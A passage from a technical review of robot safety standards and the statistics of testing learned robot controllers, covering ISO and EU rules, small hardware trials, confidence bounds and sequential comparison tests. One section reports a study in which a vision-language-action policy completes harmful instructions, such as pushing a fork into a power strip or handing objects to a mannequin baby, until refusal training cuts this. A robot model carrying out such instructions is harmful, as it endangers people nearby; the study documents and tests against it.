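ISO 10218 does not cover many of the places where developers hope to use learned policies. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the scope statement for Part 1, excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. ISO 13482 covers service robots for personal and commercial use, but the edition in force dates from 2014, before vision-language-action models existed. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes a replacement that covers conditions for physical contact between people and robots and adds information on functional safety. ISO registered this replacement as a final draft in July 2025. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a French news summary of a buyers' guide, reported in September 2026 that the replacement was still awaiting final approval.

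Conventional safety functions don't solve the problem that a two-legged robot may fall over if someone cuts its power. ISO is writing a separate standard for industrial robots of this kind, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It includes two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing machines, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A humanoid in a home would come under ISO 13482 instead.

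By June 2026 the text had reached the committee draft stage, which is still early. According to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the working group, development began in July 2025 and has a three-year timeline, so publication before mid-2028 looks unlikely. Le Fil Robotique reports that none of five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots, including this one, had been published by September.

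No published standard among these sets a number of trials for a learned controller, because they set a level for each safety function and leave the rest of the robot's behaviour to the manufacturer's risk assessment. China may eventually set such a number. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the country's industry ministry released a draft for public comment that proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for testing and grading the robots' capabilities. The report mentions no minimum amount of testing.

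### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The EU recognised the new ISO 10218 under the directive in September 2026, so until the regulation takes effect, a manufacturer who follows the standard can presume that the robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

For learned systems, the most important change is in the law's list of high-risk categories. The list includes safety components that perform their safety function through machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machinery with such systems built in. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that manufacturers cannot certify these systems themselves and that an outside body has to assess them. If the learned system is built into a machine, this requirement applies only to that system, not to the whole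 robot. A network that stops the arm when it sees a hand would probably fall into this category, but a policy that only moves cups, on a robot with a conventional protective stop, probably would not.

The word "probably" is needed because the law does not define "self-evolving". Developers normally fix a network's weights before they sell the robot, so its behaviour no longer evolves in the ordinary sense. Cristal Standards (2025) reports considerable debate over the term and suggests that it covers more than many technologists would assume. If it covered only systems that keep learning after sale, most of today's learned safety components would not need the compulsory outside assessment, although they raise the same statistical questions as those systems.

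The European Union also sets design requirements in the regulation's third annex. For every control system, the manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither an operator nor the machine's own learning may change settings in a way that could create a hazard. If the behaviour is self-evolving and the machine operates with some autonomy, further duties apply:

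- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

The first of these duties applies to the policy itself as well as to safety functions. An engineer can enforce a movement space with conventional limits on position. A "defined task" is harder to specify for a VLA that accepts any verbal instruction, and a manufacturer would have to show somehow that the robot doesn't do something else. The annex sets no failure rate or number of trials for this purpose. Its requirement that errors in the control system's logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations" is absolute, and no amount of testing can demonstrate that a robot meets it, because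 an upper confidence bound on the failure rate never reaches zero. Where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the annex requires the manufacturer to come as close to it as possible.

The regulation exempts machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, so these requirements would not apply to some of the robots in published trials.

### The AI Act after its 2026 amendment

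The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would originally have imposed detailed duties on high-risk AI in machinery, on top of those in the Machinery Regulation. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an EU amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a separate section of the act's list of product laws, so the act's duties on risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy no longer apply directly to such AI. The only parts of the act that now apply are the rule that determines what is high-risk, a new article on real-world testing, and a set of closing provisions that mostly amend other laws.

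The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. Among the technical requirements, Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. This is the closest EU law comes to a rule on sample size, since providers need enough trials to show that a system meets a probabilistic threshold. But providers choose the threshold, and the article doesn't mention a confidence level.

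EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational safety in Europe, expects in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. There are no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation yet, and until there are, manufacturers may rely on those recognised under the AI Act. For up to a year and a half from January 2027, an outside assessor may therefore have to judge a machine-learned safety function without any detailed EU requirement on how much test evidence is enough.

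The amendment also affects which learned systems count as safety components. It excludes AI that serves only automation, convenience or performance and has no bearing on safety, but the European Union adds that a system does count if its failure would endanger health and safety. A policy that moves a heavy arm among people serves automation, but its failure could injure someone, so it seems to count. The AI Act would treat it as high-risk only if the product also needs an outside safety assessment under the law covering that product. For machinery, that depends on the unresolved meaning of "self-evolving".

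Under the article on real-world testing, EU countries may let manufacturers test high-risk AI in machinery before selling it. The manufacturer and a national authority must agree on a plan for each test. The law sets no minimum number of trials or hours, but the authority could require a minimum in the plan before the test starts.

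## Small safety studies on real robots

Published studies offer little guidance to an authority that wants to set a minimum number of trials. Most hardware tests of learned policies include too few trials to establish a low upper bound on any failure rate, and many record only task success.

### How many trials are usual

In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) reviewed 13 papers on VLAs from 2023 to 2025. The papers typically ran 10 to 20 hardware trials per condition (one policy on one task), and none gave a confidence interval. If no safety failures occur, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 26% for 10 trials and 14% for 20.

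The papers on OpenVLA and π0, two widely used VLAs, report about ten trials per task. Nvidia's GR00T N1 was tested 15 times per task, three times with each of five objects. Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels, was tested 20 times on most tasks but only five times on cooking shrimp. RT-2's developers ran about 6,000 trials in total, but only roughly 10 to 15 per task. The only recent exception Arkhangelskiy found is the TRI LBM Team's evaluation, which included 50 hardware trials per condition and a statistical analysis.

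Kress-Gazit and colleagues had criticised this style of reporting in 2024. They wrote that papers commonly gave a success percentage with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the definition of success. Authors also rarely analysed the results statistically or described how their robots failed, although a safety claim depends on all these details.

The paper's remedies require few extra resources. It recommends that the team write detailed success criteria before testing and have someone other than the writer apply them, because a second person is more likely to notice an ambiguity. The evaluator should alternate between policies within one session without knowing which is running, and answer a fixed list of questions after each run, such as whether the robot collided with anything. But these recommendations are mainly about task performance. In the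 paper's sample report, on a robot that puts an energy bar on a tray, collisions with other items did not count as failures.

Reporting has improved a little since then, but sample sizes have hardly grown. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that about two thirds of the robot-hand papers published since 2025 state a trial count, compared with three fifths of earlier ones. The median has stayed near 20 trials per condition since 2024.

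Some recent papers do give intervals. *HAF-VLA* (2026), on humanoid control, reports one for every set of ten trials. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) has 30 trials for each task and condition, and *DreamAvoid* (2026) has 40 for each task and method. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) reports a larger hardware evaluation, with 2,430 trials of nine policies. Each policy attempted 90 scenes three times, for 270 trials. At least one policy often got the same result in all three attempts at a scene, so its effective sample size is probably well below 270.

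All these intervals describe task success. Arkhangelskiy's own benchmark, in which four policies moved objects from one bin to another, is closer to a safety record because it counts how often the operator had to trigger a safety stop. The share of trials with a stop ranged from 2.0% to 18.6%. The lowest rate, 3 stops in 151 trials, has an upper bound of 5.1%.

### A navigation robot with and without a shield

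Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, tested a safety measure on a physical robot by switching the measure off. Their system, FEARL, uses a large model to interpret the instruction and a small network to choose the action. A separate program, the shield, replaces any action that would move the robot towards an obstacle that is already too close. For example, it stops the robot from driving forward when something is within 20 centimetres straight ahead.

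The robot was a Stretch 2, a wheeled machine with an arm. It had to follow a verbal instruction to drive to one of three areas marked on the floor of a space about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. The shield used distances from a laser scanner. In 18 trials with the shield on, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. It reached its goal equally often with the shield off, but collided in 27.8% of trials.

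Corsi and colleagues do not separately state how many trials they ran without the shield, but the percentages point to 18. Five collisions in 18 trials is 27.8%, and 11 successes in 18 is 61.1%, matching the reported rates. The next larger number of trials that could produce 27.8% is 36. Nine trials per version, for a total of 18, could not produce either percentage. The comparison is therefore almost certainly 0 collisions in 18 trials with the shield against 5 in 18 without it.

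For the shielded robot, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/18), or 15.3%.

Whether the shield made a difference is a separate question, which Fisher's exact test can answer for samples this small. Suppose the shield had no effect and five of the 36 trials would have ended in a collision anyway. The probability that all five would fall among the 18 unshielded trials is

C(18, 5) / C(36, 5) = 8,568 / 376,992 = 2.3%.

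If the shield had no effect, the opposite result, with all five collisions among the shielded trials, would be just as likely. Adding the two probabilities gives a p-value of 0.045, the probability of a result at least this uneven under that assumption. The difference is therefore just barely significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and a single disputed label could have changed that. With four unshielded collisions instead of five, the p-value would have been 0.10. With one shielded collision in addition to the five unshielded ones, it would have been 0.18.

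The shield probably helps. It was designed to prevent exactly these collisions, and the equal success rates suggest that it didn't do so merely by stopping the robot from moving. A developer choosing between the two versions should therefore use the shield. But a buyer who needs to know how often the shielded robot will hit something can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 15% in that room. Even showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 trials without a collision.

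Corsi and colleagues write that on the physical robot the safety mechanism "remains fully effective". Their data support the claim that it is effective, but there are too few trials to show that it is fully effective. They acknowledge that systems with very strict safety requirements would need an infeasible number of trials, and they base their guarantee on a mathematical analysis of the small network instead. That guarantee assumes properly calibrated sensors, among other things, and hardware trials can reveal whether such assumptions fail in practice. For instance, the scanner measures distances in a single plane, so the shield might not detect a table edge above that plane. Eighteen trials in one small space could easily fail to reveal such a problem.

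### Three other hardware studies

The same calculations apply to other attempts to make VLAs safer. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter called AEGIS to an existing VLA. A vision-language model identifies the obstacle most likely to be in the way, depth cameras locate it, and the filter changes the arm's motion as little as possible to keep the gripper clear. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of filter and also trains policies on more varied demonstrations, so that the robot can still finish its task after a detour.

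In *HAZARDARENA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied robots that competently carry out harmful instructions, such as pushing a fork into a power strip. They trained a policy on examples of refusing such instructions and compared it with one trained only on safe tasks.

The table covers the trials that used the filter or the refusal training. Chen and colleagues define a safety failure as a completed harmful instruction.

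| Hardware study | Trials | Safety failures | Upper bound (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Not stated | None reported | Cannot be calculated |
| Huang and colleagues, one task and policy | 20 | 0 | 14% |
| Huang and colleagues, all 12 combinations | 240 | 0 | 1.2% on average |
| Chen and colleagues, one instruction | 100 | 0 or 1 | 3.0% or 4.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, all five instructions | 500 | 2 | 1.3% on average |

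In their hardware section, Hu and colleagues describe two tasks, each at two levels of difficulty, and refer readers to a video. They report that the unmodified policy hit the obstacles, while the robot with AEGIS avoided them and performed consistently with the simulated results. If the evidence were one collision-free run in each of the four situations, the upper bound on the collision rate would be 53%. In simulation, where they ran 1,600 trials, the robot with AEGIS collided in 22% when the filter and policy controlled only the gripper's position, and in 31% when they also controlled its rotation. At those rates, four runs in a row would be free of collisions 37% and 23% of the time, so a few successful demonstrations don't rule out a collision rate of almost a third.

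The paper reports that the filter can fail when the vision-language model picks the wrong obstacle or the system underestimates the obstacle's size. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit something. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the system has correctly identified and enclosed the obstacle, but this step went wrong most often.

Huang and colleagues tested two VLAs on two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer. An obstacle blocked the direct path in every trial. Without the filter, policies trained on ordinary demonstrations collided in all 20 trials of each task. With the filter, no policy collided, regardless of which of three sets of demonstrations it was trained on. Huang and colleagues conclude that the filter "ensures safety for every method" and report a collision-free rate of 1.00 ± 0.00 in each filtered condition.

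That notation could mislead readers into thinking the collision rate is known exactly. The figure after the plus-minus sign is the standard deviation of the 20 outcomes, which is zero whenever all outcomes are the same. The upper bound on the collision rate for each condition is still 14%. Pooling all 240 filtered trials lowers the bound to 1.2%, but only for the average over the 12 combinations of task, VLA and training data. That average would also be about 1.2% if one combination had a collision rate of 14% and the other eleven had a rate of zero.

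These rates are also per trial with a blocked path. If an obstacle blocked the way in one task out of ten in normal use, a 14% collision rate would be 1.4% per task, assuming the robot never collided when the way was clear. Twenty trials with an obstacle are therefore more informative than 20 ordinary ones, provided the tester knows how often obstacles occur.

The same study also shows that it is much easier to demonstrate danger than safety. In the sponge task, a policy trained with the varied demonstrations collided in 4 of 20 trials when the team switched off the filter. The true collision rate is therefore at least 7%, with 95% confidence, so varied demonstrations alone do not make the policy safe. Comparing those 4 collisions with the 0 that occurred with the filter on gives a p-value of 0.11, which is weak evidence that the filter improved this policy. The evidence for the filter comes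 mainly from the other comparisons, in which the unfiltered robot collided far more often.

Chen and colleagues used much larger samples. They tested π0 on a Franka Panda, a common research arm, with five kinds of task. Each kind had two safe instructions and one harmful one, and they ran 100 trials of every instruction under each form of training. After training on safe tasks alone, the policy completed the harmful instructions in 198 of 500 trials (39.6%), including 82 of 100 for a task that involved handing an object to a baby, represented by a mannequin. After refusal training, the total fell to 2 of 500, while success on the safe tasks stayed about the same. A difference this large leaves no reasonable doubt that the refusal training worked for these instructions.

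The 1.3% bound applies only to the average of five specific instructions, with objects placed within 5 centimetres and 15 degrees of fixed positions. More trials of those five instructions would not extend it to a sixth harmful one. The bound also covers only completed harm. After refusal training, the robot mixed cleaning products successfully in only 31% of the safe trials, so it might well have tried to carry out a harmful version and failed. Chen and colleagues therefore accept a low completion rate as evidence of refusal only if the robot also rarely starts on the harmful task.

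### The case for small studies

Small samples are much better at revealing common failures than at bounding the rate of rare ones. A failure that occurs in 10% of trials has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 trials, but one that occurs in 1% of trials has only an 18% chance.

In the energy-bar test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, 20 trials per policy were enough to show that two policies failed in quite different ways. The policies succeeded in 13 and 14 trials, so their success rates gave no reason to prefer either. When the first policy failed, it was mostly because it didn't grasp the bar or dropped it. The second picked up the bar every time, but in six trials it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. A developer would fix these problems in different ways, and someone who works beside the robot might mind a dropped object more than a misplaced one.

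A few hardware trials can also expose a large sim-to-real gap. In simulated indoor navigation, two unshielded versions of FEARL collided in 1.3% and 2.7% of trials. If the physical robot had collided in 2.7% of trials, the chance of five or more collisions in 18 would have been below one in ten thousand. The gap also reflects a difference in inputs, because the physical robot did not have the overhead picture of the room that the simulated versions used. Still, a developer could conclude from 18 trials that the simulated collision rates did not apply to the robot as built. Detecting a rise from 2.7% to 5% would have taken hundreds of trials.

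Several papers give their hardware experiments a limited role. *NoTVLA* (2025) reports 20 physical-robot trials per task and method and treats them as "deployment sanity checks"; its main evidence comes from simulation and other comparisons. *HAF-VLA* warns against taking its ten-trial results as evidence of statistically significant differences. Chen and colleagues call their hardware study a controlled check on whether the simulated findings transfer, although it comprised 3,000 trials according to their protocol.

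There are also practical and ethical reasons to stop early. After 20 collisions in 20 trials, Huang and colleagues could be 95% confident that the unfiltered policies they tested had a collision rate of at least 86%. They would have learned little from further trials, which would have put more wear on the arm. *RoboPSer* (2026), which studies a robot hand that spins pens, reports 10 to 40 trials instead of 50 for some tests, to limit wear and overheating. It gives intervals so that readers can see how much precision was lost. Stopping early to protect people or equipment is statistically sound if the test plan allows for it.

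When a test would put people at risk, however, a team can sometimes avoid a small sample by using harmless substitutes. Chen and colleagues used a soft mannequin in place of a baby, an unlit cigarette and an unplugged power strip, and a supervisor stood by with an emergency stop. Nobody was injured when the robot completed a harmful instruction, so they could let it do so 198 times. Such substitutes can show whether a robot will make a dangerous movement. They are less useful for finding out how badly the movement would hurt someone, or whether a real child would reach out and change what the robot does.

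## Tests that compare two controllers

Most robot studies run two or more policies and report which one did better. Huang and colleagues, for example, tested the same policies with and without a collision filter. Such a test can show that a policy is safer than a baseline, usually the controller it would replace. Showing that the policy is safe enough to use requires a different sample.

### Safer than the baseline

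If the baseline collides in 5% of trials and the new policy in 1%, the new policy is clearly safer, but with one-minute trials it would still hit something about once every 100 minutes of continuous work. Conversely, a policy that completes 299 trials without a collision has an upper bound of 1% on its collision rate, yet it may be no safer than its baseline.

To plan a comparison, a tester chooses two probabilities. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good policies, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, usually 80%, so even a well-planned test misses one real improvement in five. If the true rates are p₀ and p₁, the number of trials needed per policy is roughly

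n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for 5% significance and 80% power. For success rates of 60% and 70%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or 353 trials per policy. For collision rates of 5% and 1%, it gives 7.85 × 0.0574 / 0.0016, or about 280. The table uses a slightly more exact version of the formula and a rate of 14.8 trials an hour, which Sandhu and colleagues achieved with one operator.

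| True rates of the two policies | Trials per policy | Robot time for both |
|---|---|---|
| Success in 60% and 70% | 356 | 48 hours |
| Collisions in 5% and 1% | 285 | 39 hours |
| Collisions in 0.5% and 0.1% | about 2,930 | 396 hours |

The comparison in the second row has a gap of four percentage points instead of ten, but it needs fewer trials than the first because rare outcomes vary less from sample to sample. If both collision rates are ten times lower, however, the test takes about ten times as many trials.

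With 50 trials per policy, a tester has about an 18% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 70% success. For collision rates of 5% and 1%, the chance is about 2% with Fisher's exact test. Finding "no significant difference in collisions" after 50 trials is therefore almost no evidence that two policies are equally safe. Small comparisons work when the effect is very large. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the unfiltered robot collided in 20 of 20 trials and the filtered robot collided in none.

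### Adding trials until the result is significant

A team that runs 50 trials of each policy and narrowly misses significance will be tempted to run 50 more and test again. If the two policies are equally good, the first test has a 5% chance of finding a difference anyway. A second test on all 100 trials raises the total chance of a false finding to about 8%. The total is less than 10% because the second test reuses the first 50 trials, so the two errors overlap. With five equally spaced tests the chance is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%. If the team can keep adding trials and testing without limit, it is certain to find a "significant" difference eventually.

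Barnard's test is a standard method for comparing two success rates after a fixed number of trials. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) used simulated data to show that repeating the test as results come in raises its false-positive rate above the nominal 5%. A tester can prevent this by dividing the 5% among all the planned repetitions of the test, but then the test often misses real differences.

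The temptation to stop testing at a convenient moment is greatest when two policies perform similarly, because the lead can change several times. It did when Snyder and colleagues had a robot arm put a carrot on a plate 100 times with each of two vision-language-action models. A team free to stop at any point could have chosen which model won.

### How STEP works

Snyder and colleagues designed a sequential test called STEP, which a team can check after every pair of trials. The procedure has five steps.

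1. The team states its hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the new policy succeeds no more often than the baseline, and the alternative is that it succeeds more often.
2. Before the first trial, the team fixes the significance level and the maximum number of trials per policy.
3. STEP spreads the permitted error evenly over those trials. With a 5% level and a maximum of 200, the chance of a false positive in the first 20 trials can be at most 0.5%.
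4. A computer works out the stopping regions, also before testing starts. After n trials of each policy, the evidence consists of two success counts. For each n, the program marks as many pairs of counts as it can as grounds for stopping, provided that equally good policies would rarely reach them. Nobody knows the policies' true success rates, so it checks this condition for about 100 possible rates.
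5. After each pair of trials, the team looks up its two counts and makes one of three decisions: reject the null hypothesis, accept it, or continue.

"Accepting" the null hypothesis requires strong evidence that the baseline is better. If the trials run out first, the test ends without a decision, which does not mean the policies are equally good. For a safety comparison, a team can count every trial without a collision as a success and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged.

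In hardware tests, STEP saved the most trials when the two success rates were far apart. Two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. With a maximum of 200 trials, STEP would have stopped after 21. Raising the maximum to 500 delayed the decision by only two trials, so a team loses little by setting a high maximum. The 50 trials used only five starting arrangements, each run ten times, so the finding may not extend to other arrangements.

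At the other extreme, in the carrot test, the VLA Octo succeeded in 68% of trials and the VLA OpenVLA in 76%, and no method reached a decision after 100 trials of each. If those were the true rates, even an ideal test would have needed about 500 trials per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Snyder and colleagues report that STEP needs up to 40% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. A comparison of two versions of Octo in simulation shows that the saving was largest in hard cases. The table gives the number of trials per policy before each test reached a decision, at a 1% significance level for each task.

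| Simulated task | Success rates | SAVI | Lai | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel | 8% and 39% | 33 | 35 | 33 |
| Eggplant in basket | 40% and 56% | 192 | 123 | 119 |
| Stacking cubes | 0% and 3% | 329 | 403 | 199 |
| All three | | 554 | 561 | 351 |

Because SAVI (safe anytime-valid inference) sets no maximum number of trials, it has lower power when two policies perform similarly. Lai's method sets a maximum but performs poorly when rates are near 0% or 100%. Safety tests usually involve such rates, so the cube-stacking row is the most relevant. STEP needed 199 trials of each policy to distinguish a success rate of 0% from 3%, which is mathematically the same problem as distinguishing a collision rate of 0% from 3%. This is a single result, and repeating the comparison could take more or fewer trials.

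### The Toyota comparison

A sequential test controls only errors due to chance, so the trials must also be fair. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team compared policies trained first on many tasks and then on a particular one with policies trained on that task alone, to see whether the broader training helped. The team ran 1,800 hardware trials and over 47,000 simulated ones, with 50 hardware trials and about 200 simulated trials for each combination of task, policy and condition.

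Because the hardware trials were blinded and randomly ordered, lighting and wear affected all policies about equally. Arkhangelskiy measured the effect of one such test condition in PhAIL, his bin-to-bin benchmark. The policy GR00T completed 58% of its work when the camera and the destination bin were on the same side, but 36% when they were on opposite sides. That drop was larger than the gap between GR00T and its closest rival.

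For the same reason, a team should run the baseline itself instead of copying a success rate from another paper. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found that no two papers on robot hands used the same success criterion. One required the hand to hold an object for 20 seconds, while another required only half a second.

The TRI LBM Team aimed for tasks with success rates near 50%, because two policies that nearly always succeed, or nearly always fail, are hard to tell apart. The team stresses that the relative results matter most, since making a task easier or harder shifts the absolute rates. This design is sensible for comparing policies, but the success rates are not predictions of how well they would perform in a real kitchen.

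Across all tasks combined, the policies with broad training did better, both in simulation and on hardware. Differences on single tasks were harder to establish. The team tested five complex tasks on hardware, such as coring and slicing an apple, and could distinguish the two kinds of policy by success rate on only two. The team notes on its project page that 50 trials usually leave a confidence interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and that many results in robotics papers may be noise.

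The study corrected for comparing several policies on one task, but not for testing many tasks, so a few of the differences it found on single tasks may be false positives. It also tested only one trained copy of each policy, and training again with the same data might produce a better or worse one.

Correcting for comparisons among several policies makes tests longer. *AnyRank* (2026), on ranking many policies at once, notes that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of policies. Five policies make ten pairs, and if a team divides a 5% error allowance equally among those pairs, distinguishing collision rates of 5% and 1% takes about 480 trials per policy, compared with 285 for a single pair.

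### Partial credit and completion times

Under pass/fail scoring, a trial in which the robot cores the apple and then drops the knife counts the same as one in which it never moves. The TRI LBM Team therefore also recorded how many steps of the task the robot completed. With that measure, the team could distinguish the policies on four of the five complex hardware tasks.

Snyder also led the work on *Beyond Binary Success*, which provides a sequential test for such scores, called N-SCORE. Each trial gets a score between 0 and 1, and the test keeps a running total of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the tester updates it:

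X becomes X × [1 + ξ × (new policy's score − baseline's score)].

The factor ξ lies between 0 and 1, and the method sets it using only earlier trials. If ξ is 0.5 and the new policy completes six of eight steps while the baseline completes four, X grows by 12.5%. If the new policy is no better on average, X does not grow on average, and Ville's inequality limits its chance of ever reaching 20 to one in twenty. The tester can stop as soon as X reaches 20 and declare the new policy better at the 5% level. When both policies in a pair fail, pass-or-fail scores leave X unchanged, but partial credit still changes X in many of those pairs because one policy completed more steps than the other.

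The team applied the test to the Toyota data, with five tasks in simulation and five on hardware. The figures below are total trials for both policies. When a test could not reach a decision on a task, they include all of that task's trials.

| Method | Simulated trials | Hardware trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |

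The often-quoted saving of up to 70% was in simulation, and the saving on hardware was about 43%. One task in each set remained undecided under every method; on hardware, that task was installing a bicycle brake rotor. The tests also measure slightly different things, since a policy can complete more steps on average without finishing the whole task more often.

Arkhangelskiy gets more information from each trial by recording how long placements take. For each policy and object, he plots the share of placements completed by successive times, such as 10 and 20 seconds. If the robot loses an item or the operator triggers a safety stop, he treats the completion time as infinite, so the curve levels off below 100%. His test measures the largest vertical gap between two policies' curves for each object and averages these gaps over four objects. He estimates how large a gap chance alone would produce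 by resampling whole trials, because placements within a trial tend to go well or badly together.

The test could distinguish GR00T from a policy called ACT at 80% power with 25 trials per cell (one policy with one object), and OpenPI from ACT with 30, for a total of 100 to 120 trials per policy. Comparing success rates at a fixed time limit did not reach 80% power for either pair. For the closest pair, OpenPI and GR00T, the new test had 63% power at 30 trials per cell, and Arkhangelskiy estimates that it would need about 45 to reach 80%.

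These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. They come from drawing repeatedly from trials already run, which treats the observed difference between two policies as the true one. The test also gave false positives about 6% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, when checked on policies that did not differ.

A significant result means only that the two controllers' curves differ, and the curves can cross. ACT had more very fast placements than OpenPI and GR00T but was slower on average, so the better policy depends on what the user needs.

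### Task progress and harm

Partial credit helps support a safety claim only if higher scores go with less harm, and a robot that completes more steps may also spend more time holding a knife. Counting collisions can also mislead. In one simulated task in the Toyota study, turning a cup upside down, the policy with broad training never left its starting position in 89 of 200 trials. Those trials lowered its success rate but would have made it look safer in a count of collisions.

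PhAIL's time curves have a similar problem, because an item dropped outside the workspace and a safety stop both count as an infinite time. ACT dropped items outside the workspace most often but needed the fewest safety stops. A safety comparison therefore has to use the stops alone, which provide less evidence. ACT had 3 stops in 151 trials and SmolVLA, the weakest policy, had about 22 in 118, a difference too large to be chance. OpenPI had about 7 in 165, which is not significantly different from ACT. If these were the true rates, distinguishing OpenPI from ACT would take about 970 trials of each. An appendix to the paper gives different stop rates, including 0% for ACT and 12.2% for SmolVLA, so researchers need to define a stop as carefully as they analyze the counts.

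A tester could instead give N-SCORE a graded measure of danger, such as the peak contact force in each trial. But the test compares averages. A policy whose contact force peaks at 20 newtons in every trial has a higher average than one that peaks at 5 newtons in 99% of trials and 500 newtons in the rest, yet most people would consider the first policy safer.

An upper limit on the new policy's collision rate has to come from that policy's own trials, because a comparison doesn't provide one, even if it counts actual collisions. If the new policy collides 3 times in 285 trials, the upper bound is about 2.7%, so it could be significantly safer than its baseline and still miss a 1% limit. Efficient comparisons leave a looser bound because they stop early. If a test ends after 14 trials of each policy, the ordinary formula gives a bound of at least 19%, even if the new policy never collided.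 The true bound is higher because that formula doesn't allow for early stopping.

Developers who update a robot already in use often need to show that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. Finding no significant difference in a test doesn't show this, since a small test will usually miss a real difference. Developers have to choose the largest acceptable increase in risk and then rule out anything larger. If both versions collide in 1% of trials, ruling out an increase of more than one percentage point with 95% confidence and 80% power takes about 1,200 trials of each.

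## Simulation studies with many episodes

A simulator can run thousands of episodes, so simulation studies rarely have to draw conclusions from 18 or 20 trials, as many hardware studies do. But many of those episodes repeat nearly the same situation, so the policy may have faced few distinct situations even when the total is large.

### Fifty episodes in each of 66 scenarios

*ForesightSafety-VLA*, the benchmark that sorts trials into safe and unsafe successes and failures, contains 66 tabletop scenarios. Its developers made existing simulated tasks more dangerous by adding hazards such as hot cookware, tightening the space around fragile objects, or requiring the robot to do things in a certain order. At every time step, the software computes a safety margin, for example the distance to a hot pan minus the smallest allowed distance. A negative margin is a violation, and a small positive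 one counts as a warning.

Each policy ran 50 episodes per scenario and test setting, spread over three random seeds. Covering all 66 scenarios therefore takes 3,300 episodes per policy in each test setting. The table gives the results for four policies as shares of all episodes.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | All unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 21% |
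| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 36% |
| Diffusion Policy | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 42% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 49% |

The benchmark reports no confidence intervals. Treating the 3,300 episodes as independent would give a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way on OpenVLA-OFT's 21%, which is too narrow because the 50 episodes of a scenario share the same hazard, instruction and much of the same movement. For example, if the direct route to a pot passes over a hot plate and the policy always takes that route, nearly all 50 episodes will be unsafe.

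Scenes and seeds can link episodes in the same way. Different tasks in one kitchen share its lighting and furniture, and episodes with the same seed may have identical object positions, depending on how the software uses the seed.

### The design effect

Statisticians describe this kind of dependence with the intraclass correlation, ρ. Here it is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios. If every scenario has the same failure rate, ρ is 0. If each scenario always ends the same way, but some end safely and others don't, ρ is 1. With m episodes per scenario, the uncertainty is the same as if the total number of episodes had been smaller by a factor called the design effect:

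design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of episodes / design effect.

Suppose ρ is 0.2 for OpenVLA-OFT. The unsafe rate in a single scenario would then typically differ from the 21% average by about 18 percentage points, which seems plausible for such varied hazards. With 50 episodes per scenario, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8. The 3,300 episodes therefore give only as much precision as about 306 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 1.4 to 4.6 points.

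The next table keeps ρ at 0.2 and changes the design.

| Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Total episodes | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 10 | 660 | 236 |
| 66 | 50 | 3,300 | 306 |
| 66 | 500 | 33,000 | 327 |
| 660 | 5 | 3,300 | 1,833 |
| 660 | 50 | 33,000 | 3,056 |

Running ten times as many episodes in the same 66 scenarios barely increases the effective sample size, which cannot exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ, in this case 330. Spreading the original 3,300 episodes over ten times as many scenarios increases the effective sample size sixfold.

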